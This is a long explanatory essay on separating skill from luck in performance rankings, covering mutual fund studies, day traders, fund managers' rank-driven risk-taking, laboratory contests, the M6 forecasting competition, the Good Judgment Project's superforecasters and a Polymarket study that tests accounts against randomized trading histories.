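In "Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns" (2010), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French estimated each US share fund's alpha from its monthly returns between 1984 and 2006, allowing for common styles as well as the market. They subtracted that alpha from the fund's returns, leaving an artificial fund with the same volatility and no advantage after costs. Then they drew months at random, with replacement, to create 10,000 alternative histories. Each history used the same months for every fund, so funds that shared a bet did well or badly together. The simulated records show how good the best of several thousand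 funds should look when all of them have just enough skill to cover their costs.

Fama and French compared real funds with simulated ones whose managers had just enough skill to cover costs. After costs, the real funds did worse at almost every rank, and only the very best did about as well as their simulated counterparts. With fees added back, the best funds did better, and the worst did worse, than luck could explain. Managers do seem to differ in skill, but few have enough to earn back their fees.

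They estimated that true alpha before fees varies among funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. If the part of a fund's return that style and the market do not explain has a volatility of 6% a year, the shrinkage formula with this estimate gives five years of results a weight of only 18%. The weight reaches 50% after 23 years.

Under those assumptions, about 56% of funds in the top half by estimated alpha over one five-year period should be in the top half over the next, compared with 50% under pure luck. For the top quartile, about 32% should repeat instead of 25%. Shared styles can move the share that repeats by tens of percentage points, as the small-cap table showed, so a scorecard based on raw returns could easily miss skill of this size, and could also show persistence where none exists.

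### Day traders who keep winning

Traders who place many short-term bets, such as day traders, who buy and sell the same share within one day, can show their skill sooner. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean (2014) studied day traders in Taiwan from 1992 to 2006. They ranked the traders by their results in one year and measured the traders' results in the next.

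The top 500 traders went on to earn 0.61% a day on their day trades before fees and 0.38% after fees. The bottom-ranked traders lost 0.12% a day before fees and 0.29% after. These returns come from a later year that played no part in the ranking, so selection cannot explain the gap. The gap is evidence that some traders have skill, but less than 1% of day traders could reliably make money after fees.

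The number of bets helps explain the difference from mutual funds. If a trader makes one trade a day for 250 days, and each result has a standard deviation of 2%, the average result has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, much less than the 0.38% that the best traders went on to earn. A growth fund also holds its shares for 250 days, but if its return for the year depends on whether growth stocks beat value stocks, it has effectively made one large bet.

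A trader can make many trades without making many independent bets. A day trader who buys technology shares every morning during a boom is repeating one bet, and a good record could end with the boom. The Taiwanese data cover 15 years, so a single boom is unlikely to explain the whole result. Researchers have the same reason to check whether good records last on the prediction market Polymarket, where some accounts make thousands of bets.

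### When money follows the winners

A skilled fund manager may also lose an advantage by becoming popular. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, Berk and Green (2004) model managers who differ in skill but all find it harder to earn extra returns as their funds grow. A manager with $100 million can buy an undervalued small company without moving its price much, while one with $10 billion can't. Investors learn about skill from past returns and move their money to where they expect the best return after fees.

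For example, suppose a manager can beat the market by 5% on a tiny fund, and this advantage shrinks by one percentage point for every $1 billion invested. The fee is 1%. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $4 billion, where the manager beats the market by 1% before the fee and matches it after. Another manager, whose advantage starts at 2% and shrinks at the same rate, attracts only $1 billion. Investors in both funds end up earning the market return, but the first manager collects $40 million a year in fees and the second $10 million.

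If the first manager then has a very good year, investors may raise their estimate of the initial advantage from 5% to 6%. They add another $1 billion, and the expected return after fees goes back to zero. Past returns predict how much money investors will add but not the fund's later returns after fees, even though the manager is skilled and investors have judged that skill correctly. A lack of persistence in returns after fees is therefore weak evidence against skill.

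In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) measured skill in dollars by multiplying a fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the amount of money it managed. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds persisted for as long as ten years. By this measure, a fund that beats its benchmark by 1% on $5 billion shows more skill than one that beats it by 3% on $100 million, although the smaller fund would rank first by return.

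The model fits some of the evidence badly. It implies that money should leave poorly performing funds until they can earn the market return again, but Carhart found that the worst funds kept losing. Fama and French also found that most funds do not earn enough to cover their costs, though the model predicts that they should. The reversal among small-cap funds also fits poorly, because new money should pull winners back towards an ordinary return, not push most of them to the bottom.

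Forecasters can rarely use this defense. A 70% forecast is as accurate when a million people read it as when ten do, so a skilled forecaster should keep scoring well after becoming famous. If a celebrated forecaster falls back to the middle of the ranking, luck in the original record is a better explanation than popularity. An exception might be a forecast that changes the event, as when predicting a bank run leads people to withdraw their savings.

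### Do losing managers take more risk?

Volatile funds can reach the extremes of the rankings without trying to, but fund managers also have a reason to seek volatility, because investors pour money into the funds with the best calendar-year returns. A manager who is well behind in June has little to lose from a risky bet in the second half of the year, much like a forecaster who needs an unlikely result to win a contest.

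In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) tested whether fund managers adjust their risk in response to their rank partway through the year, using 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They split the funds into winners and losers partway through each year, then divided the volatility of each fund's monthly returns in the rest of the year by its volatility up to that point. If managers ignored their rank, winners and losers should have been equally likely to have a high ratio. Losers had high ratios more often, and the pattern became stronger in the later years, as the fund industry grew and investors became more aware of performance.

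In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Busse (2001) challenged the finding that losing funds raise their risk. Splitting the year in half leaves only six monthly returns in each half for estimating volatility. An estimate from six independent returns has a typical error of about 30%, compared with about 6% for one from 125 daily returns. When Busse used daily data, the effect disappeared. Busse traced the monthly result to a bias in the volatility estimates. One day's return is often related to the next day's, and this changes how widely monthly returns swing even when the manager has not changed the fund's risk.

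Chevalier and Ellison (1997) had avoided this problem in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* by looking at the shares that growth funds and growth-and-income funds actually held, rather than inferring risk from a handful of returns. They first estimated how much new money a fund could expect at each level of annual return. Towards the end of the year, funds tended to make their portfolios riskier when the estimates implied that managers had a reason to gamble, and safer when they implied a reason to play safe. This supports the idea that managers respond to rank, though their incentive depends on more than whether a fund is winning or losing. Laboratory contests can test that response more directly because the experimenter sets the prizes and the available bets.

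Fear of dismissal can reverse losing managers' incentive to take more risk. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, found that when the market had done well in the first half of the year and jobs were fairly safe, losing managers raised their risk relative to winning ones. After a bad first half, when funds were more likely to close or replace their managers, losing managers cut their risk. This fits March's model, in which extra variance hurts anyone who mainly needs to avoid coming last.

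## Laboratory contests and the M6 competition

Laboratory contests involve much less guesswork about incentives and risk than the fund studies do. The M6 competition of 2022–23 fell somewhere between the laboratory and the fund industry. Teams invested at real market prices but competed for published prizes, and the organizers recorded every portfolio.

### Two players and one lead

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied a contest in which two people choose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. One player may start with a lead, and the results of the two risky strategies may be correlated. In their model, the best choice depends on both the lead and the correlation, and laboratory subjects mostly behaved as the model predicted. Leaders tended to play safe when the risky results were independent, but were more willing to take the same risk as their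 rival when the results were correlated.

To see why, suppose the leader is 10 points ahead. The safe strategy adds a fixed number of points, and the risky one adds the same number on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If the rival takes the risk and the leader plays safe, the leader wins 69% of the time. If both take risks and their results are independent, the leader wins 64% of the time. But if their results have a correlation of 0.9, they mostly rise and fall together, and the leader wins 87% of the time.

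The leader therefore wants to do whatever the rival does, and the rival wants to do something different. If the rival knew that the leader would take the correlated risk, playing safe would raise the rival's chance of winning from 13% to 31%.

The experiment shows that people can follow this logic when they face one opponent, two options and a known lead, but not how a professional would behave with hundreds of rivals, uncertain odds and clients who may leave after a bad year.

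### Lotteries that differ only in shape

In *Rank matters*, Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014) put subjects in groups of ten and gave each subject 15,000 tokens. In each of twelve periods, subjects had to buy 100 shares, which they could spread across several lotteries. One kind of lottery lost 15 tokens per share five times in six and gained 75 otherwise. Another gained 15 five times in six and lost 75 otherwise. A third gained or lost 20 with equal chance. All had an average result of zero. Each kind came in two versions, one with a single die roll for the whole group and one with a separate roll for each subject.

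In some groups, participants saw only their own results and earned money in proportion to their tokens. In others, they were paid the same way but also saw how they were doing relative to the rest of the group. In the remaining groups, pay depended entirely on rank, with the largest rewards at the top.

When subjects knew their relative position, those behind favored the lotteries with a small chance of a large gain, and those ahead favored the ones with frequent small gains. If one period is left and rivals stand still, someone 40 tokens per share behind can catch up only by winning the 75 tokens, while someone 10 tokens per share ahead would lose the lead five times in six with that lottery but only one time in six with its mirror image.

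The pattern was almost the same whether or not rank affected pay, and it disappeared when subjects could not see how others were doing. Dijk and colleagues concluded that the desire to rank highly was the main cause. If that is right, a leaderboard can encourage gambling even without a prize.

Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, attributes the same finding to an unpublished 2011 paper by Lin, *Fund convexity and tail risk-taking*, and describes that paper as experimental. Lin's title suggests a study of funds, so its status as a second laboratory test is doubtful.

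Since every lottery had the same average payoff and published odds, skill could not matter. The experiment therefore did not test whether professionals with a real edge would give some of it up to improve their rank.

### Would professionals do the same?

Kirchler and colleagues compared finance professionals with students in a 2018 study, *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*. According to a follow-up paper, *Social motives and risk-taking in investment decisions*, the professionals took more risk when they saw an anonymous ranking that did not affect their pay, while students in the same setting did not respond to rank. Laboratory studies of students may therefore understate how much rankings affect professionals' risk-taking.

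The findings about unpaid rankings conflict, however. Unlike Dijk and colleagues, Gärling, Fang and colleagues (2021) found in *Financial risk-taking related to individual risk preference, social comparison and competition* that comparing people with others did not motivate them to compete unless they also had an incentive. Differences between the tasks or the subjects could explain the conflict.

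The evidence is more consistent when prizes depend on rank. In *Winners and losers in investment competition* (2024), subjects raised the risk of their portfolios when their rank was low, and also when it had just fallen, regardless of its level. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, found that subjects took more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants could win. In an experiment by Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012), groups of three competed for a single prize awarded after nine rounds, and subjects put more into a risky lottery when they reviewed their results more often.

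Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) gave subjects much more freedom, letting them use an interactive tool to choose the shape of their own distribution of results as long as the average stayed the same. Their choices matched the main predictions of a model of how a contest's structure affects risk-taking. Because the average was fixed, the experiment is a better model of fund managers than of forecasters, who worsen their expected score whenever they distort a probability.

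A contest should therefore encourage a lot of risk-taking if, like M6, it pays a few people at the top and updates its leaderboard often.

### How M6 worked

M6 was the sixth in a series of forecasting competitions named after the researcher Spyros Makridakis. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes its rules and results. It covered 50 large US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like shares and usually track an index. Every four weeks, for twelve rounds, teams could submit forecasts and a portfolio for these 100 assets.

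The forecasts were about relative performance. For each asset, a team gave the probability that its return over the next four weeks would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on up to the highest. The organizers used the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories:

RPS = (1/5) × Σ (*F*ⱼ − *O*ⱼ)²

Here *F*ⱼ is the probability the team gave to the asset finishing in category *j* or lower, *O*ⱼ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all five categories. Lower scores are better, and a near miss adds less to the score than a wide one. If an asset finishes in the top fifth, a team that gave the next fifth down 100% scores 0.2, while one that gave the bottom fifth 100% scores 0.8. The forecasting benchmark gave every category 20%, which always averages 0.16 because exactly 20 assets finish in each category.

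For the portfolio, a team could buy assets or take short positions, which gain when the price falls. The score was the portfolio's total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns. This is a Sharpe ratio with values about 15 times those of an ordinary annual ratio. The investment benchmark held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

The M6 competition awarded $300,000 in prizes for forecasting, investing, and the "duathlon", which averaged a team's ranks in the other two. The top five teams in each category won prizes for the full year, and the top three won prizes each quarter.

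Of the 226 teams that entered, 163 took part from the start and could win the full-year prizes. Only 26 sent a new submission in every round, and 39 submitted once and left their forecasts and portfolio unchanged for the whole year.

### Forecasting skill and investing skill

Only 38 of the 163 teams beat the forecasting benchmark, none by more than 2.5%. In investing, 47 teams beat the benchmark, which is 29% of all teams, or 32% of the 148 that did not copy it.

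If the two results were unrelated, we would expect about 11 teams to beat both benchmarks (47 × 38 ÷ 163), and 11 did. Among the 138 teams that made their own forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04.

The forecasting results show some sign of lasting skill. Three teams beat the benchmark in all twelve rounds. If each of the 163 teams had an even chance in every round, the expected number would be 0.04. In investing, the most successful team beat the benchmark in eleven rounds. Under the same assumption, there is about a 40% chance that at least one team would do that well.

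A team can forecast well in this contest without knowing which prices will rise. Staněk, who entered M6, reports in *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (2024) that the forecasting model succeeded entirely by predicting volatility. A volatile share is more likely than a steady one to finish in either the top or the bottom fifth, so giving both ends a higher probability improves the score. But a volatility forecast does not show whether to buy the share or bet against it, and Staněk's early attempts to turn the forecasts into a reliably good portfolio failed.

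Makridakis and colleagues also concluded that teams took far more risk than the accuracy of their forecasts justified, which added a large random component to returns. When they rebuilt portfolios from the most accurate fifth of forecasts, the median score rose from 2.5 to 3.3. But they picked out those forecasts after seeing the results, so nobody could have used this method at the time. Rebuilding portfolios from the least accurate fifth lowered the median score from −1.4 to −3.2.

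### How much of the investment ranking was luck?

Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* that the best team's annual Sharpe ratio was 2.58. Among 163 unrelated teams with no skill, the best ratio over the same period should be about 2.7. Many teams held similar portfolios, though, so the best ratio from luck alone should be somewhat lower.

Staněk tested this more carefully, with the null hypothesis that all the teams, including the benchmark, had the same expected Sharpe ratio. A standard test compares the observed differences with a theoretical distribution that is unreliable with so many teams and only one year of data. When Staněk simulated 163 equally good teams, the test wrongly found differences between them every time.

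Staněk therefore built a comparison from the teams' actual portfolios. In each round, the procedure either kept a team's portfolio or reversed every position in it, with equal probability, so that no team could expect to gain or lose. Repeating this many times shows how much the teams' ratios would differ by luck alone. In simulations, this version wrongly rejected equality about 5.5% of the time at the 5% level.

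It gave a *p*-value of 0.926 when applied to the real results. If the teams were equally good, differences at least as large as those in M6 would appear about 93% of the time. This does not prove that they were equally good, and Staněk says some may have had real skill.

Schneider and colleagues reached a seemingly different result when they rejected the hypothesis that every team's alpha was zero, with a *p*-value below 0.0001. But when they compared each team with the S&P 500 separately, only five of the 163 alphas were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance, and four of the five were negative. Their joint test may have the same problem Staněk found in the standard test, or its result may reflect the poor teams more than the good ones.

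They also simulated an investor who, each round, put all their money into the ten teams with the best returns in the previous round. An initial $100 shrank to $87.46. Following the ten worst teams instead would have turned it into $106.95, while the average team finished with $97.60.

If past rank reflected only luck, both investors should have ended near the average. The reversal looks more like the one among small-cap funds, where many leaders had made the same bet. The investment benchmark rose by about 4% in the first round, fell by 6% in the second, rose by 2% in the third and fell by 6% in the fourth. It fell by 7% in the eighth and rose by 11% in the ninth. Teams that led because they had bet on the market's direction would often have been wrong four weeks later. Eleven changes of round are too few to suggest that the same pattern would appear in another year.

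### A strategy built to finish first

Staněk also simulated the contest to see what it would take to win. Typical teams held random portfolios, with slightly more long positions (assets they had bought) than short ones. A single team with a different strategy then competed against 162 of them:

| Strategy | Average score | First place | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random portfolio | 3.0 | 0.6% | 6.1% |
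| Equal amounts of every asset | 6.4 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Skilled, nearly double the market's score | 11.8 | 1.5% | 14.6% |
| Skilled, nearly triple the market's score | 18.3 | 6.8% | 31.7% |
| Built to finish first | −6.8 | 1.9% | 8.8% |

Even a team that could expect nearly double the market's risk-adjusted return would miss the top ten about six times in seven. An equally weighted portfolio of every asset scored more than twice as high on average as a random portfolio, but it was less likely to win because its result rarely differed enough from everyone else's.

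The strategy in the last row could not predict returns. It chose only what share of its positions should be long or short, based on its distance from the leader and the number of rounds left. Staněk first calculated the mix most likely to win from each possible distance before the final round, then used those results to find the best mixes for the round before, and so on back to the start.

The resulting strategy starts with mostly short positions because most rivals hold mostly long ones. If it gets ahead, or close to the leader, it switches to mostly long positions so that its returns move with its rivals' returns. If it is far behind with little time left, it goes back to shorting. This applies the logic of Nieken and Sliwka's two-player contest to a large field.

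It finishes first three times as often as a random team, but it also finishes near the bottom far more often. M6 had no penalty for coming last, so a team that cared only about prizes could ignore that risk. A version designed to reach the top twenty succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for a random team. Playing strategically therefore helped much less when more places counted, as the experiment by Schedlinsky and colleagues would suggest.

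Staněk repeated the exercise with real M6 returns and portfolios, drawing the twelve rounds at random with replacement. The strategy then came first 5.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a portfolio drawn from the real teams. But this test favors the strategy because the market did poorly that year, which helped anyone with short positions. The strategy's average score was −1.44, compared with −2.51 for the real teams' portfolios, so part of its success came from a better average, not just greater variance. The simulation with ordinary market returns is a better guide to the value of the gamble itself.

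### Why the Sharpe ratio did not prevent gambling

The M6 score removed the simplest way to gamble, because doubling every position would hardly change it. But a team's rank depends on the gap between its score and its rivals' scores, and the M6 score does not adjust for how closely those scores move together.

If two teams' scores have the same standard deviation *s* and a correlation of ρ, the gap between the scores has standard deviation *s*√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 0.45*s* for two teams that hold nearly the same shares, with a correlation of 0.9. It is 1.41*s* for unrelated teams and 1.95*s* for teams with nearly opposite positions, with a correlation of −0.9. A team can therefore make its rank much more variable by taking positions unlike those of other teams, without changing its own volatility.

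M6 teams could do this by shorting, since about 75% of the positions in the contest were long. Schneider and colleagues created 1,000 random portfolios that held only long positions and 1,000 that could hold both long and short positions. The long-only portfolios had an average correlation of 0.87 with each other, and none had a Sharpe ratio above 2, as the winners did. The mixed portfolios had an average absolute correlation of only 0.14, and their Sharpe ratios varied even more widely than those of the real teams.

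The submitted portfolios fit this explanation. Of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year, only one went to a team with an above-median share of long positions. Over the full year, 10.8% of teams below that median finished in the top ten, compared with 1.3% of the others. Teams with many short positions were also unusually common at the bottom, which suggests that their results were more variable and not simply better.

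However, these 25 places are not 25 independent tests, because the full-year ranking uses the same results as the quarters. Short sellers also had an advantage for most of the contest, because the investment benchmark lost money in each of the first three quarters. In the fourth, when the benchmark rose strongly, teams with fewer long positions still reached the top ten more often (7.1% versus 1.8%), but the gap was smaller than in the first quarter (12.2% versus zero).

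### Teams that played for rank

We cannot tell from portfolios alone whether teams shorted to win or because they expected prices to fall, but some contestants explained their reasons. Miguel Perez Michaus, who came second in the duathlon, described expanding and contracting risk "to maximize my chances for the duathlon prize". Another contestant, Shrish, won the fourth-quarter forecasting prize after submitting the benchmark forecast of equal probabilities in the last round. This was an extreme case of a leader playing safe, because that forecast always scores 0.16, so it removed all variance from the round and protected a good average.

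Staněk came fourth in forecasting, sixth in investing and first in the duathlon. Staněk describes using a strategy with negative expected returns and adjusting the portfolio's correlation with rivals' portfolios according to rank. This experience makes the analysis more credible as a description of what a team could do. However, one good finish is weak evidence that the strategy works, and a contestant who thought this way may be quicker than others to see the same strategy in rivals' portfolios.

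Strategic forecasting may also have affected calibration. Makridakis and colleagues found that, for the 38 teams that beat the forecasting benchmark, events given probabilities above 30% happened less often than predicted. They interpret this as overconfidence, but a rank-based prize also encourages teams to exaggerate, and the forecasts alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

### The organizers' view of the winners

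Makridakis and colleagues read the results more favorably. They concluded that the efficient market hypothesis (that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can consistently beat the market) held for most teams but not for the best ones. They noted that a small group had returns of about 30% and that, if scores were normally distributed, about 16% of teams would score above 6.4, far above the benchmark's 0.45.

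That last calculation says little about skill. The figure of 6.4 is one standard deviation above the teams' average, and about 16% of any normal distribution lies above that point, whether skill or luck produced it. (The actual share was 11%.)

The organizers also observed that all five forecasting winners and four of the five investment winners submitted something new in every round, and that the overall investment winner changed strategy eight times. They took this as evidence that adapting to changes can help. Adapting may have helped these teams, especially in forecasting, but a team playing for rank would also keep changing its portfolio as its standing changed. Across all teams, the number of submissions was only weakly related to performance.

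Elsewhere in the paper, Makridakis and colleagues were more cautious, saying that one year of data could neither settle whether markets are efficient nor separate skill from luck. Among the ten best investment teams, neither the teams' stated forecasts nor the forecasts implied by their portfolios explained the returns well. The researchers found little evidence that superior investment insight had produced the winning scores.

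## Human forecasters in tournaments and prediction markets

M6 lasted a single year, so nobody could check whether its winners would have won again. Some forecasting tournaments have run for several years with many of the same people, and anyone can look up every trade that an account on the prediction market Polymarket has made. These records show how many of the best performers in one period remain among the best in the next. They also allow a comparison of proper scoring rules, which tournaments usually use to grade people's probabilities, with profit, which markets use to rank people.

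### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it by recruiting thousands of volunteers and looking for the best forecasters among them.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the tournament's design. There were four seasons of about nine months, and between 85 and 147 questions resolved in each. Some volunteers gave probabilities on their own, some gave them in teams that could discuss the questions, and others traded in a prediction market with play money. Those who gave probabilities could update them at any time, and the project averaged their daily Brier scores over all the days a question was open. For days before a forecaster's first answer, it used the average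 score of the active forecasters, so nobody could get a good score just by answering the easy questions.

After each season, the project invited the top 2% of each group to become "superforecasters". Those who accepted worked in elite teams, which had 12 to 16 members each by the fourth season, and could attend workshops with their travel paid. They kept the title regardless of their scores until they dropped out or gave it up.

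Forecasters had less to gain from gambling here than in M6, because the reward went to the top 2% instead of a handful of teams and no single question counted for much. The project's version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale defined earlier for yes-or-no questions. In a season of 136 questions, being completely wrong instead of completely right on one question worsens the average by only about 0.015.

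### Did the superforecasters escape regression to the mean?

In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) reported that superforecasters stayed highly accurate over two further years, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean". But we should expect regression when nothing else changes, and much had changed for the superforecasters, who now had new teammates, workshops and a title to live up to.

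Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that the correlation between individuals' results in one year and the next was about 0.65, and that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year.

A year-to-year correlation of 0.65 is hard to reconcile with 70% of superforecasters staying in the top 2%. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average member of the top 2% is 2.4 standard deviations better than the average forecaster. With a correlation of 0.65, that group should be about 1.6 standard deviations better the next year, and only about 27% of its members should make the top 2% again. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. If both figures describe the same population, something improved the superforecasters' scores after the project had selected them.

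Working in elite teams may well have made the superforecasters more accurate. Tetlock and Gardner report that ordinary teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year, and that people who became superforecasters and joined an elite team were on average 50% more accurate the following year. Mellers and colleagues concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Some superforecasters may have been lucky in the first year and better in the second, so the results don't show that the first-year rankings contained little luck.

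Data from Atanasov and colleagues help separate these effects. In the third season, all superforecasters worked in elite teams. Those who had already spent a season in such a team had an average Brier score of about 0.171, against 0.196 for newcomers who had previously forecast alone. Both groups had earned their places with one very good season, so luck should have inflated both groups' records by about the same amount. The difference suggests that a year in an elite team improved people's forecasts, although it could also mean that the weaker members had left.

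In the fourth season, the project put 122 superforecasters in their own prediction market, where each traded alone. Two-thirds had come straight from the previous season's ordinary markets, where they had qualified by earning play money. Their market's prices had a Brier score of 0.173 over 136 questions, while an ordinary market with more than three times as many traders scored 0.215. Discussion with elite teammates cannot explain that gap, but practice might explain some of it, since most of the ordinary forecasters had joined only that season.

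The elite groups' whole advantage lay in discrimination, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Their calibration was no better, so ranking the groups by calibration would have missed this advantage. Calibration error was 0.009 in the elite teams against 0.008 in the ordinary ones, and 0.021 in the elite market against 0.011 in the ordinary market.

The project didn't leave a random half of each year's top 2% in ordinary groups, so we can't tell how much of the superforecasters' skill it discovered and how much it created. A blog contest offers a rough substitute, because the superforecasters who entered it competed alongside everyone else. In January 2022, Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, for probabilities on 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year, and 508 people answered. Alexander reported in *Who Predicted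 2022?* (2023) that the median superforecaster outscored 84% of the entrants. That is about one standard deviation above average, a real and lasting lead but far from the top 2%. The figure is rough because only a few superforecasters took part, and they had volunteered.

### Brier scores and earnings in the same tournament

The Good Judgment Project ran markets and probability forecasting side by side for three seasons. Atanasov and colleagues used this to compare how well a person's rank in one season predicted their rank in the next:

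| Seasons compared | Ranked by Brier score | Ranked by market earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Third and fourth | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Combined | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank and 0 that ranks in one season did not help predict ranks in the next. All of them are clearly above zero. The gap between the two methods is statistically significant from the third season to the fourth and in the combined data, but not from the second season to the third.

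These correlations leave out the superforecasters, which explains only a little of why they are so much lower than Tetlock and Gardner's 0.65. Removing the top 2% from a normal distribution would lower a correlation of 0.65 only to about 0.63. The elite teams may have widened the gap between superforecasters and everyone else, raising the correlation for the whole population. Different scoring or samples could also be responsible.

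Earnings depend much more on luck than Brier scores do because traders choose their stakes. Suppose someone makes 99 bets of $10 and one of $5,000, all at similar odds. The number of equal bets this record is worth is roughly the square of the total stake divided by the sum of the squared stakes, which is about 1.4. A Brier score would give all hundred forecasts the same weight, but the trader's profit or loss reflects little more than one of them.

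If luck is independent from season to season, a record deserves half the weight in judging someone's skill after (1 − *r*)/*r* seasons, where *r* is the correlation between one season and the next. That is 1.6 seasons (about 15 months) for Brier scores and four seasons (about three years) for earnings. The earlier estimate for mutual funds was 23 years.

Raw profit was still a useful way to find good forecasters. The best traders of the second season joined the elite teams in the third, where they gave probabilities and had an average score of 0.191, against 0.196 for those who had qualified by forecasting alone. Atanasov and colleagues had expected the traders to do worse, because trading well takes skills that estimating a probability does not. They concluded that markets and polls (their term for groups that give probabilities) identify elite forecasters about equally well.

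That conclusion rests on only 21 traders. The standard error of the comparison is 0.009, so a gap of 0.015, or 8% of the score, could easily have gone unnoticed. A noisier ranking should put more lucky people in its top 2%, and the elite teams may have helped them catch up. Based on the correlations, an organization choosing people after one season should prefer Brier scores.

### What a single victory is worth

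Most contests have no second season. MacKay, who probably won the York football contest by luck, estimates that its 15 to 20 best players could be ranked reliably only to within three to five places in either direction. MacKay did much worse in later contests, after other players had started to use data from the sport's governing bodies. This is an exception to the rule that a forecaster's edge, unlike a trader's, doesn't shrink when it becomes well known. MacKay's forecasts may have been as good as before, but rank also depends on how much the other players know.

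The department later replaced the Brier score with the log score, under which a player loses infinitely many points if an event they called impossible happens. Some players still gave one result a probability of 100% towards the end, and finished with a score of minus infinity.

The winner of Alexander's 2022 contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, had chosen answers to maximize the chance of coming first. The contest suited this strategy because it had 508 entrants and only one set of questions. The questions included whether Russia would invade Ukraine and whether the Dow Jones share index would end the year above 35,000. The invasion in February affected share prices, energy and inflation for the rest of the year, so anyone who had expected it, for good reasons or bad, had an advantage on several questions.

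Nobody can tell whether the winner would have won with honest answers. Among forecasters who play for rank, a good one has a better chance of winning than a bad one, so the victory is some evidence of ability. But if 84% of entrants scored below the median superforecaster, around 80 scored above that level, and many of them were presumably no better than the superforecasters they beat. As in Aldous's simulations, first place in a large field is weaker evidence of ability than a high average place over several contests.

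Correctly predicting something that hardly anyone expected can be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) showed this with a model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of economists.

Suppose new products sell 100,000 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and two forecasters each get a clue about every product. The clue equals the eventual sales plus an error that also has a standard deviation of 10,000. The careful forecaster knows that half the variation in the clue is noise and moves only halfway from 100,000 towards it. The bold forecaster reports the clue itself and has twice the average squared error.

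The bold forecaster correctly predicts 63% of the hits, the 2.3% of products that sell more than 120,000 units, while the careful one predicts only 6% of them. A journalist looking for the person who predicted a hit will therefore find the bold forecaster almost every time. But the journalist won't see that the bold forecaster predicts hits for nearly 8% of all products, and that more than four in five of those predictions fail.

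Denrell and Fang found the same pattern among economists who answered the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists with a better record of correct extreme forecasts had a worse record overall, and the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, by number and by proportion, had the worst. The survey covered only a few dozen economists over about three years, so any one person's ranking could be due to chance, but the experiments and the model support the same conclusion.

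A bold forecast can also come from good judgment. An economist with much better information than the others should make extreme forecasts and be right about most of them. To distinguish such an economist from one with poor judgment, we need to see the forecasts that failed as well as those that succeeded.

### Simulating luck on Polymarket

Polymarket keeps a public record of failures as well as successes. Its contracts pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. In *Prediction Market Accuracy*, Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026) studied 1.72 million accounts that traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025.

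The researchers used a test they call sign randomization, which Nechepurenko (2026) explains in detail in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. The test keeps the events, contracts, prices, sizes and times of all an account's trades but picks at random whether the account bought or sold. It makes one choice for each event so that related bets move together. The researchers repeat this 10,000 times and compare the account's actual profit with the simulated profits. Staněk used much the same idea for the M6 portfolios.

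Reversing a trade turns a profit into an equal loss, so the test holds the size of each event's result fixed and measures how unusual it is for so many of the large results to be gains. Suppose one account won $10,000 on one event, won $100 on each of four others and lost $100 on each of five, for a total profit of $9,900. About 37% of its simulated histories would do at least as well, because the $10,000 result is a gain in half of them. Another account that won $100 on each of ten events made only $1,000, but just one in 1,024 of its simulated histories would match that. The test therefore classes the first account as lucky and the second as skilled, although the first would rank higher by profit.

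Gomez-Cram and colleagues sorted the accounts as follows (the remaining 0.1% were market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell):

| Group | Result of the test | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | Better than at least 95% of simulated histories | 3.1% |
| Lucky winners | A profit, but not an unusual one | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | A loss, but not an unusual one | 61.4% |
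| Unskilled losers | Worse than at least 95% of simulated histories | 6.4% |

The lucky winners took about 69% of all the gains on the platform. According to The Jerusalem Post, only 12% of the accounts with the biggest profits did better than their simulations, and about 60% of lucky winners lost money when the researchers checked them on a separate set of events. About two-thirds of all accounts lose money, so the lucky winners did about as well there as randomly chosen accounts would, and past profit alone was almost no help in predicting their results.

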